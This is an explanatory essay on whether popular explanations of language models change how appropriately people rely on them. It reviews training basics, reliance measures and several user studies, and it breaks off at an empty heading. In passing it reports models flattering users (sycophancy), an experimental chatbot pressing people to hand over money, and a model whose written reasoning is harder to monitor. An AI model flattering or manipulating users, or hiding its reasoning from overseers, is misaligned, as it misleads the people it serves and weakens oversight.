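# Do simplified explanations of how language models work improve or distort people's reliance on them?

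## What are the simplified explanations, and what counts as relying on a model well?

A language model is a computer system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Few users have studied how these models work, and what most users know comes from a short explanation in a course, a news story or a company's announcement. Three explanations are common. One is that a model just predicts the next word. Another is that it is a "stochastic parrot" that strings together phrases from its training data without understanding them. The third is that it is an agent that thinks a problem through much as a person would.

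These are mechanistic explanations, or short accounts of how language models work in general. They are one type of framing, which is any description or presentation that suggests what kind of thing a model is, whether or not it explains a mechanism. Someone who asks a model about a drug dose, a legal deadline or a bug in a program has to decide whether to act on the answer, often with no way of checking it on the spot, so they rely partly on their idea of what produced it. A good explanation should help them accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Whether the popular explanations do so is an empirical question, and it is easy to get wrong because an explanation can make people much warier of a model without making them any better at spotting its mistakes.

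### How a language model produces text

The small pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers fix the list of tokens before training begins. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that appears most often. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a toy example. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab". Replacing it with a new symbol, "d", shortens the string to "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing that with "e" gives "ede". On a large body of English text, the same procedure turns a starting set of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words have their own token.

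Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Germany is", a prompt like those in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), it should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out this loop step by step.

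The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. If a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.9 and then gives a full stop 0.5, the continuation "Berlin." has a probability of 0.45. Multiplying the factors this way follows the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence and so doesn't limit how a system calculates each factor. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces this way of modelling text to Andrei Markov, who used it in the early twentieth century, and to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 took the probabilities from a look-up table of which characters tend to follow which. Modern models replace the table with a neural network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

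Training has two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over trillions of tokens of existing text and adjust its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) expresses this objective as maximising the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the second phase, the further training that chat products get, gives two sentences on Bush and his terms in office, then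 stops.

That further training is called post-training, in which developers reward a model for helpful or correct output. Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of questions with good answers, and still works token by token. Preference tuning works on whole responses. People judge which of two answers is better, and training shifts the model towards that answer and away from the other. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes a response, the program compares the result with the known answer, and training raises the expected reward. Nobody has to supply the words between the question and the answer, because any chain of tokens that ends in the right answer can earn the reward, including a long one in which the model tries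 an approach, drops it and tries another.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document one training run from start to finish. They pretrained their base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve its mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and finally trained it to handle long documents. From this they made a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before a final answer, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. Training the larger Think model took about 56 days, with 47 spent on the base model and 9 on post-training. Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models, so these proportions may not hold for them, but the order of the stages is typical.

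Post-training makes a language model harder to sum up in a sentence. The model still produces one token at a time by the same loop, but its probabilities no longer simply estimate how a typical document would continue, because post-training shifts them towards outputs that earned reward.

### Three explanations in circulation

The next-word explanation, that a model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, comes directly from that loop and has no single author after Markov and Shannon. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West teach a clear version in *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, the first lesson of an online course. They ask the reader to finish a sentence about a horse and a cow that have eaten their fill of grass and return home to the... Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. "Fundamentally, large language models are autocomplete systems," they write, like the feature that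 suggests words on a phone but vastly more powerful.

Their lesson goes further than the slogan. They describe human feedback as a second stage of training, which teaches models to hold a conversation and also makes them flatter the user. They also say that models do not reason the way people do, that models have no fundamental sense of truth and falsehood, and that no one should be lured into thinking them capable of logical reasoning. The claim that a model cannot reason is about what its mechanism can achieve, so it needs an argument beyond the fact that the model predicts tokens. This is the claim a user would act on when deciding whether to believe an answer.

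Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell (2021) coined the other sceptical phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. On their definition, a model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine and "without any reference to meaning". The mechanism is much the same as in the next-word explanation. What they add is an argument about meaning:

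1. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings.
2. The training data contain only the forms.
3. So a model trained on them has no access to meaning, no intention to communicate and no picture of its reader's mind.
4. When the output seems to make sense, the sense comes from the reader, who is used to there being a person behind the words and imagines one.

The argument depends mostly on the step from the second line to the third. A critic would object that perhaps enough form lets a system recover a good deal of what the words are about. Bender and her co-authors were also writing about particular systems, among them GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model without the reward-based post-training that chat products now get.

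"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" considers how people rely on the output of language models. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so a reader who knew no Arabic could not tell from the text that it was wrong. On this view, the phrase "stochastic parrot" is meant to correct the assumption that fluency is a sign of understanding.

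The reasoning-agent explanation, that a model pursues a goal by thinking through steps, comes mainly from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with the sentence "o1 thinks before it answers" and compared it to a human who may think for a long time about a difficult question. OpenAI also described using reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the text the model writes while working toward an answer, and reported that this taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o.

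By 2026 the popular picture of a language model had shifted from a thinker to something more like a colleague. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released that September, describes a system that fills in forms, updates customer records and asks a question when the reply could change the result. It tells users that they can delegate tasks with more confidence and rely on the model's decisions. Further down the page, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because the model can solve problems with fewer written steps. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* gives a simpler explanation, saying that the new design allows Astra "to think about your problem in a new way".

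A company can also suggest that a model is an agent without explaining how it works. Bergstrom and West call the chat window "a marketing masterstroke" because it presents the system as a conversation partner, when it could as easily have looked like autocomplete.

How accurately each explanation describes current models is a separate question from how it affects users, because a rough explanation might help people and an accurate one might mislead them.

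### Explaining the system and explaining an answer

All three explanations describe a kind of system, so an explanation such as "models predict the next word" is the same whether a particular answer is right or wrong. Other explanations are about single answers. A program that labels a book review as positive might highlight the words that decided the label, and OpenAI shows o1's users a summary of the chain of thought behind each answer. Because these explanations vary from answer to answer, they could in principle help users tell which answers are sound.

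Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed 50,390 decisions from 16 experimental conditions in which people saw an AI system's judgement together with some explanation of it, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. Across the datasets, they found no clear pattern of explanations helping people separate good advice from bad. Few of these systems were language models of today's kind, so the result carries over only loosely, but it gives some reason to expect modest benefits from general accounts of how models work. Such an account contains less information about any given answer than a highlighted word does. It can improve a user's choices only if the user works out from it which sorts of question a model is likely to get wrong, and then remembers to apply this when such a question comes up.

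An explanation leaves the user with a mental model, a working idea of the system. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction that Kulesza and colleagues drew in research on recommendation systems. A functional mental model covers how to use the system, and a structural one also covers how the system works. For example, someone who knows how to call up and edit an AI writing assistant's suggestions has a functional model. If they also know that the suggestions come from probabilities learned from text, their model is structural. Every mechanistic explanation is meant to build a structural model, which may not be the kind people need. "Check its citations" is purely functional advice that a user can follow without knowing where false citations come from.

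### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a model's answer. Researchers insist on this distinction because many earlier studies measured trust and treated it as reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may highly trust a system that agrees with them without assessing its advice, and that another may distrust a system and still have to use it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. After a lesson on language models, people may therefore report much less trust on a questionnaire but go on using the models exactly as before.

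Over-reliance is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation in 1997, called these misuse and disuse. Some researchers use a stricter measure that requires the user's own first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when the user was right at first, saw wrong advice and changed their mind. Someone who accepts a wrong answer because it matches their own is over-reliant under the plain definition, but the strict one excludes this case because we can't tell from their agreement whether the advice influenced them. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide in more than one step, which the strict measure requires.

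Both definitions assume that somebody knows the right answer. This suits quiz questions and diagnoses but fits much real use poorly because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, an answer can be partly correct, and advice about a career or a marriage has no established right answer. Records of real conversations capture behaviour outside a laboratory, but they have the same problem. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, and found that the user questioned or disputed it in 28.7% of them. The transcripts do not show which of the disputed answers were wrong, so the figure could reflect users noticing errors or users simply being suspicious.

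Telling alertness from suspicion requires two more terms. Calibration is how closely a user's confidence in a model matches how often the model is right. Discrimination is how well the user tells its right answers from its wrong ones, whatever the overall level of trust. A user can have either without the other. If a model is right 70% of the time and a user puts 70% confidence in every answer, the user is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. Another user of the same model, who feels 99% sure of each right answer and 95% sure of each wrong one, discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident and will probably accept them all.

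Berger and colleagues measure discrimination with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for any task of picking out real signals from noise. The share of right answers that a user accepts is the hit rate. The share of wrong answers that the user accepts is the false-alarm rate. The index of discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

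where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The picture behind the formula is simple enough. Each answer strikes the user as more or less plausible. Right answers seem more plausible on average, though the two groups overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The user accepts whatever clears some threshold. A second number, the response bias c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], says where the threshold sits: below zero for a user inclined to accept, above zero for one inclined to reject.

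A general warning about language models is likely to move users' threshold for accepting answers. This changes their trust and reliance, and they accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, d′, can stay the same. It rises only if they see something in the answers that they did not see before.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. When the user rejects an answer, they work the question out alone and get it right half the time. They accept 63 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and reject the other 13. They get 6.5 of those 13 questions right on their own, for a total of 69.5 correct.

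The user then takes a sceptical lesson on how language models work, and acceptance falls to 75% of right answers and 59% of wrong ones. Over-reliance has improved, since the user now accepts 17.7 wrong answers instead of 24, but the total number of correct final answers drops to 67.4. Because of the lesson, the user rejects 10.5 more right answers and still gets only half of those questions right, a loss of 5.25. The user also rejects 6.3 more wrong answers and corrects half of them, a gain of 3.15.

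| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 59% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.06 | −0.45 |
| Total correct if the model is right on 40 of 100 | 44.0 | 47.3 |
| Total correct if the model is right on 70 of 100 | 69.5 | 67.4 |
| Total correct if the model is right on 95 of 100 | 90.8 | 84.2 |

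Discrimination has hardly changed, and a d′ of 0.44 is low. Shown one right and one wrong answer, such a user would find the right one more plausible about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the figure is realistic. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled for advice without explanations, people who at first disagreed with an AI system switched to its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.43. Unlike the user in the example, those people were reluctant to take advice at all.

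The same lesson helps if the model is weak. When the model is right on only 40 of 100 questions, people have more wrong answers to catch and fewer right ones to reject by mistake, and the total rises from 44 to 47.3. At these acceptance rates, the break-even point is a model that is right about 58% of the time. Above that, general scepticism lowers the total, and the loss grows as models improve.

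In the 70-question case, the user gets more questions wrong after the lesson, but a researcher who compared only overall acceptance with accuracy could easily mistake the result for an improvement. The model was right on 70 answers out of 100. The user accepted 87 of them before the lesson and accepts 70.2 afterwards, and so appears much better calibrated.

The break-even point also depends on how well people do without the model. If the user can get 80% of the rejected questions right, the lesson raises the total from 73.4 to 76.3, even though the model is right on 70 of 100. Berger and colleagues likewise conclude that taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the human and can hurt when it is less accurate. In one of their datasets, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so those people would have done better by accepting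 more of its advice.

Better discrimination does not have this drawback. Suppose a different lesson led the original user to accept only 59% of wrong answers while still accepting 90% of right ones. Discrimination would rise to about 1.05. Since this user gets half of the rejected questions right, they would finish with 72.7 correct answers using the model that is right on 70 questions, and 50.3 using the model that is right on 40.

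## Do lessons on how models work make users more discerning or only more distrustful?

Educators use "AI literacy" to mean knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them sensibly. AI literacy lessons usually include some version of the next-word explanation, and several research teams have tested whether these lessons improve how people rely on models. Most of the lessons made people more cautious. There is much less evidence that they made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the best of it comes from a workshop in which pupils also practised using a model.

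### A four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson much like the one in the worked example. In October 2024 they recruited 36 final-year students from Estonian high schools and randomly assigned 19 of them to read a text about ChatGPT, which took 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 spent just under a minute reading only its introduction, which covered what ChatGPT is and what it does well.

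After the introduction, the longer text gave the next-word explanation, using "The dog is ___" as an example, and added that ChatGPT does not think like a human. The rest covered how to write prompts, what ChatGPT gets wrong (with screenshots of invented facts and faulty logic), and good habits such as checking facts elsewhere.

Everyone then worked through eight puzzles from a mathematics contest for children about four years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, and half of the answers were wrong in ways a careful reader could notice. One wrong answer gave an object's weight as minus 200 grams. Students decided whether to use each answer, and if they rejected it, they chose from four others.

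| | Longer text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Appropriate decisions | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| Discrimination (d′), from group averages | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Response bias (c), from group averages | −0.15 | −0.51 |

Students who read the longer text made slightly fewer appropriate decisions (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one), a gap of less than half a puzzle out of eight. They rejected almost twice as many right answers, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Their over-reliance fell, but not significantly. Puppart (2025), in *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, an Estonian thesis on the same experiment, had set two conditions for calling the lesson effective, and the lesson met neither. Over-reliance had to fall significantly,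 and students must not reject significantly more right answers.

With only 36 students, though, the estimates are very rough. Puppart and Aru's standard deviations imply 95% confidence intervals from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13 for over-reliance, and from a rise of 2 points to a rise of 33 for under-reliance. So the lesson may have reduced over-reliance by a useful amount, and the paper's title is more definite than its data justify. The lower d′ could also easily be due to chance.

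The design probably also exaggerates the harm. A student who refused an answer might have thought it was wrong, or might have wanted to try the puzzle alone. The longer text ended by reminding students that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a replacement for thinking", which is a good reason to refuse even a plausible answer. Puppart and Aru had also removed ChatGPT's answer from the four options so that students would not refuse it automatically. This meant that a student who refused a right answer and then worked it out alone could not choose it, whereas in ordinary use that student would have lost only some time.

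However, Puppart and Aru chose the puzzles so that the model was wrong half the time, and with a better model, the same caution would lead people to reject more correct answers. At these acceptance rates, people using a model that was right on 95% of puzzles would have made appropriate decisions 63% of the time with the longer text and 79% without it.

### Why the text did not help students sort the answers

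Students who read the longer text were more likely than the others to agree that they now knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, which suggests that the result wasn't due to a failure to learn. They did not report learning significantly more about its limitations, perhaps because they had already heard about them.

A better explanation is that little of what the students learned could help them tell which puzzle answers were wrong. They had read that ChatGPT makes mistakes in logic, but all eight puzzles involved logic. They had also read that its errors are unpredictable and that it sounds confident even when it is wrong. This advice is sound, but it gives a reader no reason to suspect one answer more than another.

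The students also couldn't use most of the practical tips, because they were looking at screenshots and couldn't rephrase a question or ask it again. Puppart proposes that a lesson might reduce over-reliance both directly, by making people judge a model's output more critically, and indirectly, by teaching them to write prompts that lead the model to make fewer mistakes. The experiment therefore tested only the direct route.

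Puppart and Aru attribute much of the over-reliance to fast thinking, because students who took longer over a wrong answer were less likely to accept it (a correlation of −0.41). But students who took longer over a right answer were also more likely to reject it (0.35). Slower students therefore seem to have been more reluctant to accept any answer, not better at judging answers. Taking longer may not have caused the reluctance, since students already inclined to reject an answer could have taken longer because they started solving the puzzle before deciding.

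Spotting a wrong answer didn't help students much either. They rejected 69 wrong answers but replaced only 22 (32%) with the right one, while picking at random from the four options would have given 25%. These students needed help with the puzzles themselves, which a lesson about ChatGPT could not provide.

### A two-hour workshop

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged about 13 to 15 more time and something to practise, in a workshop at a French middle school. The workshop first covered how language models generate text, why they make mistakes and why nobody should accept a fluent answer uncritically. Pupils then discussed common faults in models' answers. Finally, small groups received a goal and a draft prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it on a model, judged the result and revised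 the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to work through six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Three of the prompts contained everything the model needed. Without the pupils knowing, the other three left out important information and were likely to produce a vague or incomplete answer. For each problem, pupils judged the model's answer, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

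Pupils from the workshop used 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. They used 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2%, a difference that chance could explain. The workshop may have made pupils more cautious mainly where caution was needed, the reverse of the Estonian result, but a direct test of whether it affected poor prompts more than good ones was not significant (p = .228). Clerc and colleagues also calculated d′, a measure of how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones. It averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, and this difference was not significant either (p = .150).

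Pupils' responses to the model's answers are more convincing evidence. After using a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. Their judgements of the answer also depended more on the quality of the prompt, as expected if they were assessing what the model wrote. This is the closest either classroom experiment comes to showing that pupils got better at telling a model's good answers from its bad ones, but the evidence is indirect. To protect pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, so they inferred the quality of an answer from the type of prompt. They also ran this analysis only on cases where pupils had used the suggested prompt, and the workshop had changed which cases those were.

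Pupils who took the workshop gave slightly better final answers, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3 in the control group. Control pupils scored 4.3 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it, but workshop pupils scored no lower. The workshop seems to have helped pupils write prompts at least as good as the ones they replaced, which would help explain their better answers.

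However, the school's timetable, rather than random assignment, decided which classes attended, and nobody measured how good the pupils were at science beforehand. Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who took the workshop, missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, that could explain a one-point gap in the scores, but it would less easily explain why pupils asked follow-up questions twice as often. Some may have asked them because they had just learned that they were supposed to, which is a real change in behaviour but might not last.

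### Results from other lessons

Two earlier experiments found better results from short texts, according to Puppart and Aru's summary. In Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), people read a brief warning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from, and their over-reliance fell significantly. After participants read a five-minute AI literacy text in Morrill and Noetel (2023), both over-reliance and under-reliance fell, as they should after a good lesson.

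The type of system may be one reason for the difference. Earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, and Puppart and Aru questioned whether the results would carry over to language models, which people may trust differently. People who meet an unfamiliar system in a laboratory are still working out how much to trust it, so a paragraph of text could easily sway them. ChatGPT's users have already decided how much to trust it, often after months of use. The warnings also differed, because Chiang and Yin described a condition under which the system gets worse, which readers could check for in each case, while the Estonian students read about many possible failures but couldn't tell when to expect them.

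The lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) teaches the most about mechanism. In this 15-minute tutorial, people play the part of a language model in training. They pick the next token using given probabilities, then answer questions by imitating examples, and finally choose whichever of two acceptable responses would earn more reward. Wrong choices during the first stages raise an error score on the screen. The tutorial therefore covers post-training as well as next-word prediction.

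Fan and colleagues assigned 274 American adults to either the tutorial or a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade each of them to donate to the charity Save the Children, hand over money for no particular reason, or book a hotel it was promoting. The money was imaginary, but participants were asked to treat it as real. Those who took the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (p = .045). The chatbot succeeded less often with them in all three situations, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial made people more resistant to legitimate and manipulative requests alike.

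The researchers also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 compared with $63 on average) and less to the chatbot with no good cause ($43 compared with $61). But few people in each group agreed to pay the second chatbot, so these averages are uncertain. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation, so the explanation of how models work may not have been what made people resist.

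Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.1 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale after the tutorial and from 4.9 to 4.5 after the video. The two lessons would therefore have looked equivalent on a questionnaire, even though people behaved differently afterwards.

Teaching people to write better prompts may not be enough either. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then with GPT-4o. Halfway through, they all watched an AI literacy video that included a warning about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. One group then learned general rules for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to keep their assumptions out of prompts and to ask the model for criticism and evidence.

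Neither group's final rankings were more accurate after the videos than before. In the group that learned about avoiding sycophancy, the model became much less likely to place a user's mistaken items where the user had, but it repeated those items about as often as before. Because everyone saw the first video, the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it, but it shows that a lesson can change how people and models interact without improving the resulting decisions.

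### Do people who know more about AI rely on it better?

A short lesson might not be enough to improve how people rely on AI. If knowledge of AI improves reliance over the long run, people who already know a lot should rely on it better than people who know little. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) makes the optimistic case that greater AI literacy changes how students use AI rather than reducing their use, as they check and evaluate more and hand over less of their thinking.

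The largest body of evidence is about whether people want to use AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI, then rated how much they would let a chatbot write their assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it to submitting its text unchanged. Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or half a point for ten answers.

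In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and feared its effects more. They were also more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe at it, which Tully and colleagues believe explains why they were still more enthusiastic about it. An accurate account of how AI works might therefore reduce use by making it seem less magical, though these are correlations and nobody in the studies received a lesson.

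The pattern also depends on the task. In the last of the seven studies, people who knew more were less keen on AI for tasks that seem to call for distinctly human traits, such as a sense of humour, but keener on it for other tasks. They could be showing a kind of discernment by choosing AI for work that suits it, or they could just as well be mistaken about what suits it. Tully and colleagues asked about preferences and past use but did not check whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

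The link may be weak for language models. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study in which 401 people reported how often they had used five types of AI tool. People who knew less about AI tended to have tried more image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was not significant after adjusting for age, income and a few other traits. It was significant with the controls that Tully and colleagues had used, but a result that depends on the choice of controls is weak evidence.

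Other studies come closer to measuring reliance, but their results conflict. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) of clinicians choosing treatments with AI advice. Clinicians who described themselves as not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment the AI recommended as those who were extremely familiar with it. By itself, this shows only that clinicians who knew more about machine learning were harder to sway. They may have rejected good advice along with bad. Puppart and Aru also cite a more encouraging finding by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), that people with more background knowledge of AI were less prone to both over-reliance and under-reliance.

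However, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, had people solve logic problems with an AI system and then estimate their scores. Participants overestimated their scores, and those with higher AI literacy judged themselves less accurately. Familiarity with a tool may make people confident in whatever they produce with it. The study measured how people assess their own performance, which is not quite the same as judging a model's answers, but someone who is too sure of the joint result has little reason to check it.

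Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure literacy. Tully and colleagues used tests with right and wrong answers, while many others ask people to rate their own understanding of AI, which is a poor guide to how they will use it. In the French study, pupils' scores on a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and familiarity with it had almost no correlation with their final marks (0.01). In the American study, the role-play raised self-rated literacy, but the ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion.

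### Mechanism, warnings or practice

Chiang and Yin tested a brief warning, but most of the other lessons combined several parts. None of the experiments compared teaching people only how models work with giving them only warnings or only practice, so any view about which part works has to be inferred from lessons that differed in many other ways.

The case for teaching only how models work is weak. Students in Estonia felt they understood the mechanism better but were no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Americans who acted out the whole training process became harder to persuade, whether the cause was good or bad. Learning the mechanism may help people remember or believe a warning, but no one has tested this.

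Warnings seem to help more when they identify the situations in which a model is likely to be wrong. Chiang and Yin's warning did this, and it reduced over-reliance. With only a general warning that a model can be wrong about anything, people can either accept fewer of its answers, right or wrong, or carry on as before.

Practice has the most promising results, although they come from the study with no random assignment. Clerc and colleagues suspect that the workshop made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a poor prompt, without making them much better at noticing one. This fits the small difference in d′ and the large difference in follow-up questions, as well as the limits of Koyuturk and colleagues' videos, which told people what to do but gave them no practice.

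Some of the contrast between Estonia and France may come from the tests rather than the lessons. French pupils who doubted an answer could ask another question and keep whatever was useful in the first reply. Estonian students could only accept or reject the answer, so any extra suspicion could only appear as rejection. Giving the four-minute text to students who can question a live chatbot would show whether it makes them more discerning.

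## Can understanding the mechanism make people trust a model too much?

Most lessons on how language models work have made people warier of them. But a lesson could also make people check a model's output less, because those who feel they know how a tool works may become more comfortable with it. One experiment with a language model suggests this can happen. Its result is fragile, but several older findings in psychology make it less surprising.

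### Cover letters with planted mistakes

Rismani and colleagues expected that people would supervise an AI writing assistant better if they knew how it works. Research on other machines supported this expectation. For instance, drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it does something unsafe than drivers who only know how to operate it.

They recruited 48 people who knew little about such assistants and randomly assigned 24 to each of two videos about a tool called CoAuthor. One video covered only how to use it. A writer presses the Tab key to get suggested continuations, then picks one or ignores them all. The writer can also steer the suggestions by typing an instruction in a separate box. The other video added an explanation of how the tool works. A language model produces likely continuations of the text in the editor, the program filters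 them, and anything in the instruction box goes to the same model.

Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing Tab showed up to five suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the researchers had arranged for two of every five to contain a grammar or spelling mistake. They chose this kind of mistake because it is easy to fix and people seldom disagree about it.

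The people who had learned the mechanism handed in letters with more errors, which Rismani and colleagues measured as the number of corrections Grammarly suggested per 100 words. The group that had learned only how to use the tool averaged 1.6, and the mechanism group averaged about two-thirds of a standard deviation more (t(46) = −2.316, p < .05, d = 0.67). If letters varied by about the same amount in both groups, the mechanism group averaged roughly 2.3, or two extra corrections in a 300-word letter. The test was one-sided even though the researchers had predicted that this group would make fewer errors, but the difference is still significant in a two-sided test (p ≈ .025).

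| | Use only (24 people) | Use and mechanism (24 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% | .084 |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | .015 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 | .253 (one-sided) |
| "CoAuthor was easy to use", out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 | .022 (one-sided) |
| "The suggestions were error-free", out of 5 | 1.71 | 2.13 | .072 (one-sided) |

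In other respects the letters were equally good. When the researchers rated them for relevance, flow and tone, they found no significant differences.

As one explanation, Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer video made the tool seem competent, so people trusted it too much and relied on it more than they should have. They present this as an interpretation, and they did not ask participants how much they trusted the tool. Their closest measure was the ease-of-use rating, where the difference missed the stricter .01 threshold they had set because they were comparing five kinds of rating.

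The mechanism group seems to have been worse at telling clean suggestions from faulty ones, rather than more trusting across the board. In signal detection terms, its discrimination was lower while its threshold for accepting a suggestion was roughly the same. Greater trust would have led people to accept more suggestions, but the two groups accepted about the same number per request. Both groups did better than random picking, which would have produced a faulty choice 40% of the time. In the group that had learned only how to use the tool, a clean suggestion was about four times as likely to be accepted as a faulty one, compared with a little over twice as likely in the mechanism group.

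All the participants, including those who watched the longer video, noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, and both groups on average disagreed that the suggestions were error-free. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who knew more about the tool may instead have concentrated on what a suggestion said and overlooked its grammar. This group did write somewhat more detailed instructions, such as asking the tool to mention particular jobs they had held, while people in the other group tended to type a few keywords.

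### Reasons to doubt the result

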